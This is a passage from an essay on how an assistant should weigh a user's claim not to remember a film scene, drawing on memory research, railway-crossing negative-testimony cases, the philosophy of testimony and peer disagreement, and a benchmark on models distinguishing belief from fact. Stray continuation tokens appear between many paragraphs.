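| Overnight hospital stay in the past year | 92% | *Health service utilization in IBD* |
| Burglary | 90% | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Robbery | 76% | U.S. Department of Justice |
| HPV vaccination, three doses | 71% | Chow and colleagues |
| Every hospital admission in four years | 58% | *Validity of Self-reported Hospital Admission* |
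| Assault | 48% | U.S. Department of Justice |
| HPV vaccination, one dose | 41% | Chow and colleagues |
| Assault by a relative | 22% | U.S. Department of Justice |

The two hospital figures aren't directly comparable, because the Auckland participants had to recall every admission and the Canadians only had to say whether they had stayed overnight at all. The low figures for assault also reflect more than forgetting. Victims told interviewers about 75 per cent of violent crimes by strangers but only 4 of the 18 assaults by relatives. An attack by a relative is unlikely to be that much easier to forget, so some victims probably remembered and chose not to say so. Users have little reason to hide that they remember a film scene, but they may well hide that they remember something about their health or a family quarrel.

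People are more likely to remember something that happened repeatedly, though the gain is smaller than one might expect. If each dose of the HPV vaccine had given men a separate 41 per cent chance of remembering, about 66 per cent of those with two doses and 80 per cent of those with three would have reported having had it. Only 49 and 71 per cent did. Someone who forgets one clinic visit is probably more likely than average to forget the next, and someone who forgets one viewing of a film may also be more likely to forget another.

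Over a year or two, delay made little difference. The San Jose victims reported about 74 per cent of crimes whether the period was the last three months, six months or year. Chow and colleagues found no significant difference between men whose last dose was under a year ago and those whose last dose was at least two years ago. Czaja, Blair and colleagues (1994), in *Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents*, interviewed 374 victims from police records in Illinois and found that asking about nine months instead of six made no significant difference to how many reported the crime. But they also cite earlier work on a national crime survey in which longer periods produced markedly fewer reports, partly because people forgot and partly because some left incidents out to shorten the interview.

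People forget the details of an event much faster than the event itself. Among the San Jose victims, 67 per cent gave the right month for a crime that had happened a month before the interview, but only about a third did for crimes four or more months old. In a Québec study, *Accuracy of Self-Reported COVID-19 Vaccination Status*, people were highly accurate about whether they had been vaccinated, yet 774 of them, more than half, couldn't give the date of their last dose. These results fit fuzzy-trace theory, described in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*. According to the theory, people store the gist of an experience separately from its exact details and lose the details sooner.

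A single scene is a detail of a film, and a viewer may forget most scenes within months while remembering for decades that they saw film A and roughly what happened in it. The 90 per cent figure for burglary is therefore a better guide to whether users remember seeing A than to whether they would remember a particular conversation in it.

Delay can also make people report things that didn't happen. *Consistency of self‐reported and documented historical influenza vaccination status* compared American health workers' memories of their flu vaccinations with records. Agreement was 90.5 per cent for the most recent season and 81.9 per cent for the fifth season back. Workers correctly reported at least 97 per cent of the vaccinations on record in every season, so most of the decline must have come from workers reporting vaccinations that were not on record. Few workers had gone unvaccinated in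 any season, and some may have answered yes from habit.

### "No" and "I'm not sure"

The Melbourne questionnaire let men answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", so we can compare "no" answers with "unsure" ones. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for having had the vaccine.

| Answer | Men with a vaccination on record | Men without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 661 | 151 | 2.4 |
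| No | 75 | 214 | 0.19 |
| Unsure | 343 | 221 | 0.84 |

About 65 per cent of all the men had a vaccination on record, compared with 26 per cent of those who said no and 61 per cent of those who were unsure. A "no" was therefore substantial evidence that a man had not been vaccinated, while "unsure" was hardly evidence at all. The records had gaps, since 82 men counted as unvaccinated had told a clinician they were vaccinated elsewhere. Correcting for this would probably make a "no" slightly stronger evidence, because men who remembered being vaccinated elsewhere would mostly have answered yes.

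For recent events that people know they would remember, a denial can be close to conclusive. In *Validation of self‐reported influenza vaccination in the current and prior season*, only 2 per cent of the 791 patients who denied having had the 2014–15 flu vaccine had a record of it. In the Canadian hospital study, denying an overnight stay had a likelihood ratio of about 0.08.

Similarly, a witness at a police line-up who says "he isn't there" claims to remember the culprit's face well enough to rule out everyone present, while one who says "I don't know" makes no such claim.

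A user who says "I don't remember that scene" may mean that they know the film and the scene isn't in it, or only that nothing comes to mind. A flat denial can also express the user's sense that they would have remembered the scene, and it deserves more weight than "I'm not sure" to the extent that this sense is accurate. The Melbourne men's sense of what they would have remembered was reasonably accurate, whereas Strack's participants relied on whatever the experimenters had told them.

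### How denials affect later memory

A user who has rejected a scene may return to the subject later, so it matters how the denial affects their memory. In *Forgetting having denied*, Otgaar, Romeo and colleagues (2017) showed 87 people a six-minute video of an electrician stealing from a house, then told half of them to deny details they had seen. When asked how the thief had arrived, for example, these participants had to say he came without a vehicle, although he had driven a van.

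A day later, in a yes-or-no test, the deniers recognised 78 per cent of the details they had discussed, compared with 91 per cent for people who had answered truthfully. Denying details made them more likely to forget discussing them, but did not worsen their memory of the video. In free recall, the first experiment found this forgetting only for details that had never been in the video, though a second experiment also supported the effect. The deniers had been told to lie, so a user who sincerely doesn't remember a scene may be affected differently.

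Being told by someone else that nothing happened can damage memory more. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes an experiment in which people saw slides of a restaurant scene and then saw them again with one event missing, such as the waitress taking an order. They used the second set to make up a story, and afterwards many failed to report the missing event. In another experiment, adults watched a video of a child's kidnapping. A single suggestion that something hadn't happened had no effect, but repeated suggestions led them to leave things out. A viewer who saw all of A at the cinema and later a shortened version on television could forget a scene in much the same way.

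Negation can also produce the opposite error. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played people a recorded description of a house that lasted about a minute. It mentioned six objects as present and six as absent, as in "there is no porch", and left out six others that were on the test. Participants marked each of the 18 objects as present or not present, either immediately or a week later.

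| Average number marked "present", out of six | Straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Described as present | 5.08 | 3.58 |
| Described as absent | 1.66 | 3.01 |
| Never mentioned | 1.82 | 1.84 |

After a week, people marked as present half of the objects that the recording had said were absent. The effect was largest for objects that would be odd in a house, such as a crane or barbed wire. On average, participants wrongly marked 2.88 of the six odd objects described as absent, but only 1.17 of the six that the recording never mentioned. A later study, *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, found that an indirect negation such as "I wish there were" caused just as much false recall.

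Maciuszek and Polczyk caution that the errors might have come from mentioning the objects rather than negating them. The difference hardly matters for a disputed film scene, because an argument about whether the scene is in A both mentions and denies it. If the user comes back a week later and says "Actually, I do remember it now", they may be remembering the argument. Their first answer is better evidence because they gave it before anyone had discussed the scene at length.

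### Witnesses who heard no train

American courts often faced this problem in lawsuits over accidents at railway crossings. The people suing often had to prove that the train had given no warning, and usually their only evidence was that someone nearby hadn't heard one. Lawyers called this "negative testimony", as opposed to the "positive testimony" of someone who had heard a warning.

Sometimes a witness's failure to hear a signal proved nothing. In *K. B. Johnson & Sons, Inc. v. Southern Railway Co* (Supreme Court of North Carolina, 1938), a train hit a car in the rain, and the only witnesses were the two men in the car. Both were hard of hearing, the windows were closed, the engine was running, and they had to wipe mist from the glass every few minutes. They heard no bell or whistle, but the court gave this no weight because they hadn't shown that they would have heard one if it had sounded.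 It quoted a legal treatise that calls such evidence meaningless when not hearing is "equally consistent with the occurrence of the events themselves". In the terms used for the film, such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

In a harder case from Arkansas, *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company, Thompson, Trustee, v. Rogers* (Knox, 1944), a team of mules came loose outside a church and wandered in front of a train. Their owner had to show that the crew had neither blown the whistle nor rung the bell. His witness, Hugh Patton, had been looking out of the window of his house, about 75 yards from the crossing, with the doors and windows closed. Patton was certain the whistle hadn't blown. He hadn't heard the bell either and said nothing would have stopped him hearing it, but he couldn't swear it hadn't rung. The engineer and a neighbour who lived closer to the crossing both said it had rung.

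The majority left the matter to the jury, which had believed Patton. Two judges dissented, reasoning that a man shut up in his house didn't know about the bell. Patton's own answers partly support them. He was sure about the whistle, which he was well placed to hear from his window, but unsure about the bell, which was quieter and easier to miss.

### Costack v. Pennsylvania Railroad

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had decided about fifty such cases before *Costack v. Pennsylvania R. R.* (Chief Justice Stern, 1954). At about 2:45 a.m. on 18 October 1948, four men were driving over a railroad crossing in Tarentum when a freight train hit them. Three died, and the fourth lost all memory of the accident. A lawsuit on behalf of one of the dead men claimed that the train had given no warning.

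The engineer and the fireman said the bell had been ringing for two miles and that they had sounded the horn several times, ending with a series of short blasts when they saw the car. A brakeman on the train and five people who lived near the crossing and had no stake in the case also said they had heard the horn. Two of the five had been awake, and three said the horn had woken them.

The evidence against these eight came from Sergeant Kunkel of the US Air Force, who was driving home along a street 25 feet from the tracks. He had noticed the car approaching the crossing, and when he saw the train's headlight he looked back, worried about an accident. He heard no horn and no bell, only "the train itself". His car windows were closed except for a small one, open about an inch. But he lived beside the railway, knew the sound of diesel horns and could hear them from inside his house. He also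 passed an Air Force medical examination a couple of months later. The jury believed him and found against the railway.

Stern held that Kunkel's evidence was good enough to go to a jury. He wrote that courts should consider whether a witness had good hearing, a sufficient opportunity to hear and an occasion to listen, and whether the other circumstances suggested that he would probably have heard a signal if there had been one. These tests applied equally to a witness who said "no warning was given" and one who said "I heard no warning". Kunkel wasn't consciously listening, but Stern thought it almost incredible that he could have missed repeated blasts of the horn from where he was.

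Even so, the court ordered a new trial because the verdict went against the weight of the evidence. Stern added that the trial judge should have told the jury to consider the number of witnesses on each side and whether they had an interest in the result, and explained that positive testimony is ordinarily better than negative. The court therefore considered whether Kunkel's not hearing the horn was evidence at all separately from whether it was enough to outweigh everything else.

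Justice Musmanno dissented, arguing that no testimony is truly negative, because a witness who was in a position to know and says that something didn't happen is asserting a fact. He asked why, if he went to a concert and said the orchestra hadn't played Beethoven's *Eroica*, his word should count for less than that of a man who said it had. In his view, testimony from a witness who was ten miles from the track and heard no signal is worthless, but still not "negative". He quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who thought the distinction was antiquated and that the law should discard it. He also quoted a federal judge who pointed out that if courts disbelieve such witnesses merely because their evidence is negative, people suing over a missing signal will nearly always lose.

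Musmanno thought the railway's witnesses were weaker than they looked. The fireman was the engineer's brother, and the engineer hadn't mentioned any warning in his accident report. One neighbour who said the horn had woken him admitted he had been groggy, and he had earlier signed a statement that contradicted his testimony. Musmanno also observed that people who hear a train whistle every day can honestly but wrongly remember hearing it on a particular occasion.

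Musmanno is right that a report isn't weaker evidence just because it is negative. At the concert, an attentive listener who knows the *Eroica* is about as unlikely to miss it as to imagine it, so a report that the orchestra didn't play it is as good as a report that it did. But Stern's rule holds in ordinary cases, because people miss real signals more often than they imagine them. Musmanno's remark about daily whistles is a reason to suspect that people who live beside a railway imagine signals more often than usual. It applies less well to those neighbours who remembered the horn together with the crash, since crashes didn't happen every night.

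Musmanno suggested that the horn might have sounded only at the last moment, too late to help. That could explain what several neighbours heard, but Kunkel said he had heard no horn at all. If there was a late blast, he missed it from close by, so his not hearing an earlier one is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one. He also couldn't remember where the car was when he looked back, or whether the train had already hit it. Neither judge drew any conclusion from this, but a witness who forgot such a striking detail could have forgotten the sound of a horn too.

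### What this means for a film viewer

The psychologists and the courts consider largely the same factors when they decide whether a missing memory counts as evidence. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the case of the user who doesn't remember the scene from A.

| What matters | A witness at a crossing | A viewer of film A |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Had good hearing and was close enough | Saw the whole film, in a version that would include the scene |
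| Attention | Was listening, or had a reason to | Was watching closely at that point |
| Distinctiveness | The horn was loud and unusual | The scene is striking, or touches the viewer's own life |
| Recognition | Knew what a diesel horn sounds like | Has a good enough description to recognise the scene |
| Retention | Hasn't forgotten since | Saw the film recently or many times |

If a user saw A at the cinema last month and doesn't remember a murder in the street where they grew up, that is strong evidence on every row of the table, and the assistant should seriously doubt its answer. The assistant should hardly change its mind if the user half-watched A on a flight six years ago and doesn't remember a short conversation in a lift, because that is weak evidence on most rows. Most users fall somewhere between these two.

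One serious weakness can outweigh several strengths, just as perfect hearing doesn't help a witness who was ten miles away. Even a devoted fan's memory is no help if every version they have seen lacked the scene. The user also knows the scene only from a friend's description, whereas Kunkel knew exactly what sound he hadn't heard.

The courts paid less attention than psychologists do to whether people retain what they notice. The North Carolina court mentioned that a witness may have heard a signal and since forgotten it, but its ruling depended on whether the two men could have heard one. That emphasis is understandable when a loud horn is followed by a fatal collision. But when a user last saw a film years ago, forgetting is often the most likely reason they don't remember something in it, even if they watched the whole film carefully.

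A user's objection that passes these tests, as Kunkel's did, deserves consideration but doesn't settle the dispute. If the assistant has only a vague association between the scene and A, a careful viewer's failure to remember the scene may be the best evidence available. If the assistant has found the scene in the screenplay and in several independent reviews of the version the user saw, it should keep its answer, and the most likely explanation is that a careful viewer forgot the scene.

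## Should an assistant believe what a user says by default?

The judges in *Costack* could weigh Sergeant Kunkel's word against what they knew of his hearing, his house by the railway and his drive home. An assistant usually gets a sentence or two from a stranger and has to decide how to treat it before knowing such details. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a hearer needs a reason to believe testimony or only the absence of a reason to doubt it. They use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in or out of court.

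### Reasons to trust, or no reasons to doubt

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910), gave the classic argument for needing a reason to believe what someone says. He held that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that people's reports are usually true. If people didn't mostly have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth and a dislike of being caught lying, we would have no confidence in what they say. A report is therefore evidence like any other, and its weight depends on the kind of report and the kind of person. Hume was suspicious of witnesses who contradict one another, who stand to gain, or who speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

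Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing people to perception, memory and inference. It protects hearers from gullibility, but hardly anyone has done the checking it seems to require. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits this objection to C. A. J. Coady. A hearer may need Bill's word to confirm that Alice tells the truth, and Carly's word to confirm that Bill does, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. People also don't have time to personally verify more than a small fraction of what they have learned about history or medicine.

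Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before experience. In a 1764 chapter included in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching instincts, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He claims that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. If trust came from experience, small children would trust least and worldly adults most, but Reid observes the reverse. He adds that people who examined every statement before believing it would find reasons to believe hardly "the thousandth part" of what they are told.

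Reid's successors, called anti-reductionists, say that a hearer may believe a speaker unless the hearer has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a statement that would otherwise deserve belief. Coady supports this by imagining a community whose reports never match the facts. He argues that outsiders could not work out what its members' words meant, so the fact that we understand one another shows that much of what people say is true. Tyler Burge argues instead that an intelligible statement, presented as true, normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources are a guide to truth.

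The standard objection to believing others by default is that it lets people believe too much, even the claims of an anonymous blogger they know nothing about. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, also doubts that arguments from the nature of language are enough to justify default trust. She grants that a language would die out if its speakers lied too much, but she thinks it could survive a lot of lying, and that any one speaker could lie constantly without endangering it. So the argument does little to support trusting a particular stranger.

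### Which parts of the user's reply deserve trust

Fricker agrees with the anti-reductionists that nobody can check testimony as a whole, but she denies that anybody needs to. She thinks a hearer needs reasons to trust the particular speaker about the particular statement. On her account, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if they are sincere, meaning they believe it, and competent, meaning that if they sincerely said it, it would be true. Someone notorious for getting things wrong can still be competent about what they had for breakfast.

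Fricker holds that a hearer must stay alert for signs that a speaker is insincere or mistaken, but may assume sincerity if no such signs appear. The hearer may also assume competence, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right. Her examples are familiar objects in front of the speaker, basic facts about their life such as where they work, and very recent personal memories that are "not too finely specified". On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about how well placed the speaker is to know the truth.

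This division fits "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene" rather well. An assistant can accept by default that the user has seen A, since that is a fairly basic fact about their life, though they may have confused A with a sequel. It can also accept that they don't remember the scene. But whether the scene is in A is a detail of a film they may have watched years ago, and Fricker leaves out such finely specified and distant memories. To judge that, the assistant needs an estimate of *r*, the user's chance of remembering a real scene.

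Critics have attacked the monitoring that Fricker asks for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in social psychology suggesting that people are poor at telling when a statement is false, although other researchers dispute this. If people are poor at this, watching for warning signs may add little to trusting by default. An assistant that reads typed messages has even less to go on, since Fricker expects hearers to detect insincerity largely from tone of voice and manner. Another objection is that a traveller who asks a stranger in a new country for directions to their hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing next to nothing about the stranger or how honest people there are.

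Some anti-reductionists also require hearers to be sensitive to warning signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes an exchange about this between Fricker and two such philosophers, Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, and suggests that they may differ mainly over what to call the resulting view. In practice, an assistant should do much the same thing either way. It should take the user's word about their own viewing, and stop doing so if they go on to describe the plot of a different film.

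### What speaker and hearer each contribute

Jennifer Lackey thinks each side is partly right. In her best-known example, a hearer finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien. The hearer has no particular reason to doubt it, but doesn't know whether aliens are honest, whether they write ironically, or whether the marks are really English. Lackey concludes that believing the diary would be irrational, so hearers need some positive reason to trust a speaker.

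The reason need not be strong, because in Lackey's view the hearer's evidence only has to make it rational to trust the speaker, who must also be reliable. Palermos, in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, describes her account as one in which testimony neither reduces to perception, memory and inference nor is wholly independent of them. The account fits the traveller, who knows enough to make asking sensible and learns the way if the stranger knows it.

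The account depends heavily on the alien example, and not everyone shares Lackey's reaction to it. Perrine argues in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that the counterexample fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply based on eyesight. Someone suddenly transported to a strange room sees objects through what looks like a window, but it might be a screen showing a magnified picture. If they may believe their eyes without first ruling out the screen, it is hard to see why the diary's reader must first rule out irony.

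Users are much more familiar to an assistant than the diary's alien author is to its reader. An assistant has ample evidence that people who say they have seen a film usually have, so it can easily meet Lackey's requirement for hearers, but it cannot meet the requirement for speakers on the user's behalf. If the user has mixed up two films, an assistant that responds sensibly to the objection may still end up with a worse answer because of the user's mistake.

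### When the assistant already has an answer

Most of this theory concerns hearers with no view of their own. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the conditions that define the core cases, including that a single speaker utters a single sentence and has no special expertise. The traveller looking for the hotel has no prior opinion about where it is, whereas the assistant has already said that the scene comes from film A.

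This narrows the gap between the two schools a good deal. Reid says that judgment inclines to belief "when there is nothing put into the opposite scale", but here the assistant has grounds for its own answer. An anti-reductionist treats good grounds for thinking that the scene is in A as a defeater for the user's claim that it isn't. A reductionist can't dismiss the user, because experience shows that people who have watched a film know something about what is in it. Both have to weigh the user's word against the grounds for the answer. The default of trust is still enough to accept that the user saw A, since the assistant has no evidence against that.

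Testimony can also be a defeater for what the hearer already believes. In another of Lackey's examples, an optometrist tells a patient called Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. The optometrist is usually right, but this time the drops haven't affected her vision. Persia ignores the warning and believes she sees a badger in the car park. The badger is there, but Lackey holds that Persia's belief is unjustified because she had good reason to distrust her sight. Similarly, an assistant that stays completely confident in A after a careful viewer objects may be unreasonable even if the film contains the scene. But few film viewers deserve as much deference as an optometrist discussing eye drops, and a weaker objection should at most lower the assistant's confidence.

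A defeater can count against the user's conclusion, as a screenplay that contains the scene does, or against their reliability, as evidence that they slept through the second half of the film does. Fricker also distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is unreliable, such as sleeping through half the film, from something that merely raises the question. If an assistant learns that the user watched the film on a long flight, for example, it has a reason to ask how closely they were watching.

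When testimony conflicts with other evidence, Hume's rule is to ask whether it would be more surprising for the witness to be lying or mistaken, or for their report to be true. He applied the rule to miracles, but it can also be applied to what people remember of films. It is not at all surprising for a viewer to forget a short scene, but it is surprising for a devoted fan to forget the ending, perhaps more so than for a plot summary to contain an error.

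The rule can lead a careful reasoner to a false conclusion when their experience is narrow. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled frozen water, but the prince was wrong. A model is in a similar position when its training text covers only the cinema version of A and a user describes a longer one.

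Fricker adds that the hearer should estimate the speaker's trustworthiness from what was known before the disputed statement, and keep this separate from the evidence for or against the statement itself. Otherwise the same evidence counts twice. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.90 in A, and a user who has watched the film many times would remember the scene with a probability of 0.95. As calculated earlier, that user's missing memory should lower the credence to 0.32. But suppose the assistant reasons that since the scene is probably in A, this user's memory must be worse than it seemed, and so cuts *r* to 0.6 before doing the calculation. Its credence then falls only to 0.79, because it has used its confidence in A twice, first as the starting point and then to discount the user's memory. Almost no user could change the mind of an assistant that reasoned this way.

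### One witness against many

The assistant's evidence for A is also testimony, mostly from strangers, because it comes only from what other people wrote. The assistant should hold those writers to the same standard as the user. If it demanded proof of the user's reliability but took anonymous plot summaries at face value, it would be a reductionist about the user and an anti-reductionist about the writers. It often has less information about the writers than about the user, because a model answering from its parameters usually can't identify the texts its answer came from. With a search tool, it can at least check who wrote what.

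It is less clear whether the assistant's answer is also testimony. Fricker describes testimony as passing through a speaker who holds a belief and puts it into words. She excludes anyone who treats people's utterances merely as sounds that correlate with the world, like barometer readings, and a model trained to predict text might seem closer to that. Lackey's view makes the question less pressing. She describes a teacher, Stella, who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately from a textbook. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved although Stella doesn't believe it, so Lackey concludes that people learn from what speakers say, whatever the speakers believe. An assistant could pass on a reviewer's knowledge in the same way. It could also fluently describe a scene that nobody ever wrote about, in which case the answer wouldn't come from any witness.

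If witnesses support the assistant's claim, the dispute looks like one user against many people. Reid thought that the number of witnesses, their disinterestedness and "the impossibility of collusion" could make testimony irresistible. With plot summaries, the usual danger is copying. Suppose the assistant starts from even odds that the scene exists, and a summary mentioning the scene counts as much as a viewer who remembers it. Using the earlier figures, such a viewer multiplied the odds by 12. The user is an ordinary viewer whose missing memory divides the odds by about 2.4.

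| Summaries that mention the scene | Odds on A after the user's objection | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Two, written independently | About 61 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Two, one copied from the other | About 5 to 1 | 0.83 |

A hundred websites that repeat one summary are no better as evidence than the summary itself. The user watched the film, so they have an independent source. If no summary mentions the scene and the assistant merely associates it with A, the websites may not address the point at all. How much that omission matters depends on their coverage, in Goldberg's sense, of scenes like this one.

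### Disagreement between equals and unequals

In a separate literature, philosophers discuss how people should respond when someone equally well informed and equally clever disagrees with them. In David Christensen's much-discussed example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and regard the other's figure as about as likely to be right as their own. Adam Elga defends a similar view, that each should give the other's judgment equal weight. Philosophers call such views conciliationist.

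Christensen's best argument is that neither friend has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. "I got $43, so my friend must be wrong" assumes the point in dispute. Christensen therefore asks each party to judge the other's reliability on grounds separate from the disputed reasoning, which is close to Fricker's warning about counting evidence twice. He allows exceptions for extreme cases. If the friend calculates a share larger than the whole bill, it is reasonable to conclude that the friend made a mistake.

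Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other didn't, the bill still supports the first friend's figure, but a view that moves both to the same middle position ignores that support. Views that let a person keep their original belief in such cases are called steadfast. In his later work, Kelly accepts that disagreement is evidence too, but insists on counting it together with the original evidence. Someone who has reasoned badly usually feels just as sure as someone who has reasoned well, so they can easily misuse a steadfast view to justify keeping their belief. Conciliationism also has a problem, because able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its defenders should be less sure of it.

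An assistant's developers can partly avoid this dispute by testing the assistant's accuracy. If the answers it gives with a credence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten on questions of that type, 0.9 is a fair starting point that doesn't rely on the assistant's opinion of its own reasoning. If they are right only six times in ten, Kelly's appeal to the original evidence gives the assistant little reason to stick to its answer, because the assistant has been misjudging what that evidence supports.

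A user and an assistant are seldom equals in the required sense. The friends at the restaurant look at the same bill, but the assistant has read about the film while the user has watched it. The conciliationist's problem also properly arises only when the user says that the scene isn't in A, because a user who says only "I don't remember that scene" hasn't contradicted the assistant.

Suppose they do say so, and that the assistant is right about questions of this type with probability *p* and the user with probability *q*, making their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, the probability that the assistant is right, given that they disagree, is

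*p*(1 − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

When *p* and *q* are equal, this is one half, as conciliationists would expect. If the question concerns the plot of a famous film that the user saw long ago, *p* might be 0.9 and *q* 0.7, and the assistant is right in about 79 per cent of disagreements. If it concerns an obscure film that the user watched last night, the figures might be reversed, and the assistant is right in only about 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why no general policy of deferring to users or overruling them can be correct, since who is better placed to answer changes with the question, even within one conversation.

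### Can an assistant wrong the people it doubts?

Giving a speaker too little credit can be an injustice as well as an error. Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker who wrote *Against Gullibility*) introduced the idea of testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she defines it as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the sort of person they are. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white Alabama jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. The jury sends an innocent man to prison and also wrongs him as someone who knows what happened and can say so.

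An honest misjudgment is not testimonial injustice on this account. For example, a hearer who doubts an expert because of misleading information about the expert has only made a mistake. An assistant that gives every user's memory too little weight is stubborn and may do harm, but this isn't testimonial injustice either, because the assistant isn't treating anyone worse for who they are.

An assistant would come much closer to testimonial injustice if it doubted some users more than others because of their apparent identity. For example, it might doubt a patient's account of their symptoms more when the patient writes in dialect or mentions being old. Whether a program can be prejudiced is debatable, since prejudice in Miranda Fricker's sense involves an ethically bad resistance to evidence, and it isn't obvious that a model has any such attitude. The user would still be believed less than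 an equally well-placed person for a reason unrelated to the truth, and a prejudice common in the training text might be the cause. Developers can test for this without settling the philosophical question by giving the assistant the same objection from users who differ only in such details and comparing how much its answer changes.

Unequal treatment can be fair. A nurse's word about hospital routine deserves more weight than a visitor's, because nurses know more about it. A uniform rule can also affect people unequally. If an assistant always prefers written sources, it will most often overrule people whose lives and communities writers have covered least.

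Believing every user cannot be the remedy. José Medina argues that credibility is comparative, so giving one person too much of it can leave others with too little. In the film example, those others are the reviewers, who also saw A and aren't there to object.

### Strangers with unknown motives

Friends have reputations to protect, and a colleague who lies may face consequences at work. An assistant's user is often anonymous, and some users make false objections on purpose to see whether the assistant will give way.

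Reid thought people naturally tell the truth and lie only when tempted. So an unknown motive is a weaker reason for doubt than a visible one. Hardly anyone gains by pretending not to remember a scene in a film. A customer who tells a shop's assistant "I don't remember agreeing to that charge" may gain a refund, and Hume would have counted that interest against them. The customer may well be honest, but the assistant has more reason to look for a record of the agreement. Fricker would add that people rightly check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

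Even a few insincere users limit how much any user's word can change the assistant's credence. Suppose one user in five would object regardless of what they remembered, just to test the assistant, and the rest object exactly when they have no memory of the scene. For the ordinary viewer, with an *r* of 0.6, the difference is small: the likelihood ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.54, and a credence of 0.90 in A falls to 0.83 instead of 0.79. For the devoted fan, with an *r* of 0.95, the ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, and the credence falls only to 0.69 instead of 0.32. The assistant would keep its answer, even though it should doubt that answer if it knew the fan was sincere.

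The possibility that a user is insincere barely affects the weight of a weak objection, but it can remove most of the weight of a strong one. Claims of exceptional knowledge lose the most weight, because anyone can type "I've seen it thirty times." A user can restore some of it by giving details that only someone who knew the film well would be likely to get right, such as what happens just before and after the point where the scene is supposed to come.

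## What can one person's experience correct, and what can it not?

Someone who has watched a film has seen everything an assistant might describe in its scenes. Most experience covers less than the claims people use it to dispute. A patient who took a drug knows what happened to one patient, and a tourist who spent a wet week in Lisbon knows about one week. An honest user can therefore be almost certainly right on one point and of little help on another, sometimes in the same sentence. A user who says "Those tablets gave me a rash" saw the rash but inferred that the tablets caused it.

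| What the claim is about | What a user might say | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Their own life and sensations | "I had a headache all day." | Very strong evidence |
| A place or event they attended | "The museum was shut on Saturday." | Good evidence |
| Whether something ever happens | "It does snow there in June. I walked through it." | Enough to refute "never", if true |
| How often something happens | "That's common. It happened to me." | Weak evidence |
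| What caused something | "It was the tablets." | Weak evidence |

A user who attended an event is a good source on a disputed detail only if they were well placed to notice it and still remember it, as with the witnesses at railway crossings.

One true exception is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe in frost, could have been proved wrong by a single true report of it. How readily an assistant should believe such a report depends on why it said "never". If it had only read nothing about snow in June, one walker's word should be enough, because most snow showers go unrecorded. If a user says that water boiled at 50 degrees in an open pan at sea level, a faulty thermometer is far more likely than a real exception. And if the assistant wrote "never" where its sources supported only "rarely", the user's exception corrects the wording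 but gives no reason to change the advice.

### Acknowledging what a user believes

Users are the best source on what they feel, remember and believe, yet language models sometimes contradict them on these matters. James Zou, a data scientist, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. The correct answer is 10 per cent, because the question is about the user's belief. Zou says that the model instead asks for more context and explains that the figure is a myth.

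Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for this kind of error with KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions. One of its 13 tasks uses the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is sometimes true and sometimes false. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, and giving it doesn't endorse X. Other tasks ask whether a statement is true, or what a third person such as Mary believes. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives average results separately for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

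| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe" when the belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in acknowledging "Mary believes" when the belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models could distinguish a belief from a fact, since they rarely made mistakes about Mary's beliefs. They made mistakes when the false belief was the user's own, typically by correcting the user. This is plausibly because assistants often have reason to correct the person they are talking to, but seldom someone like Mary.

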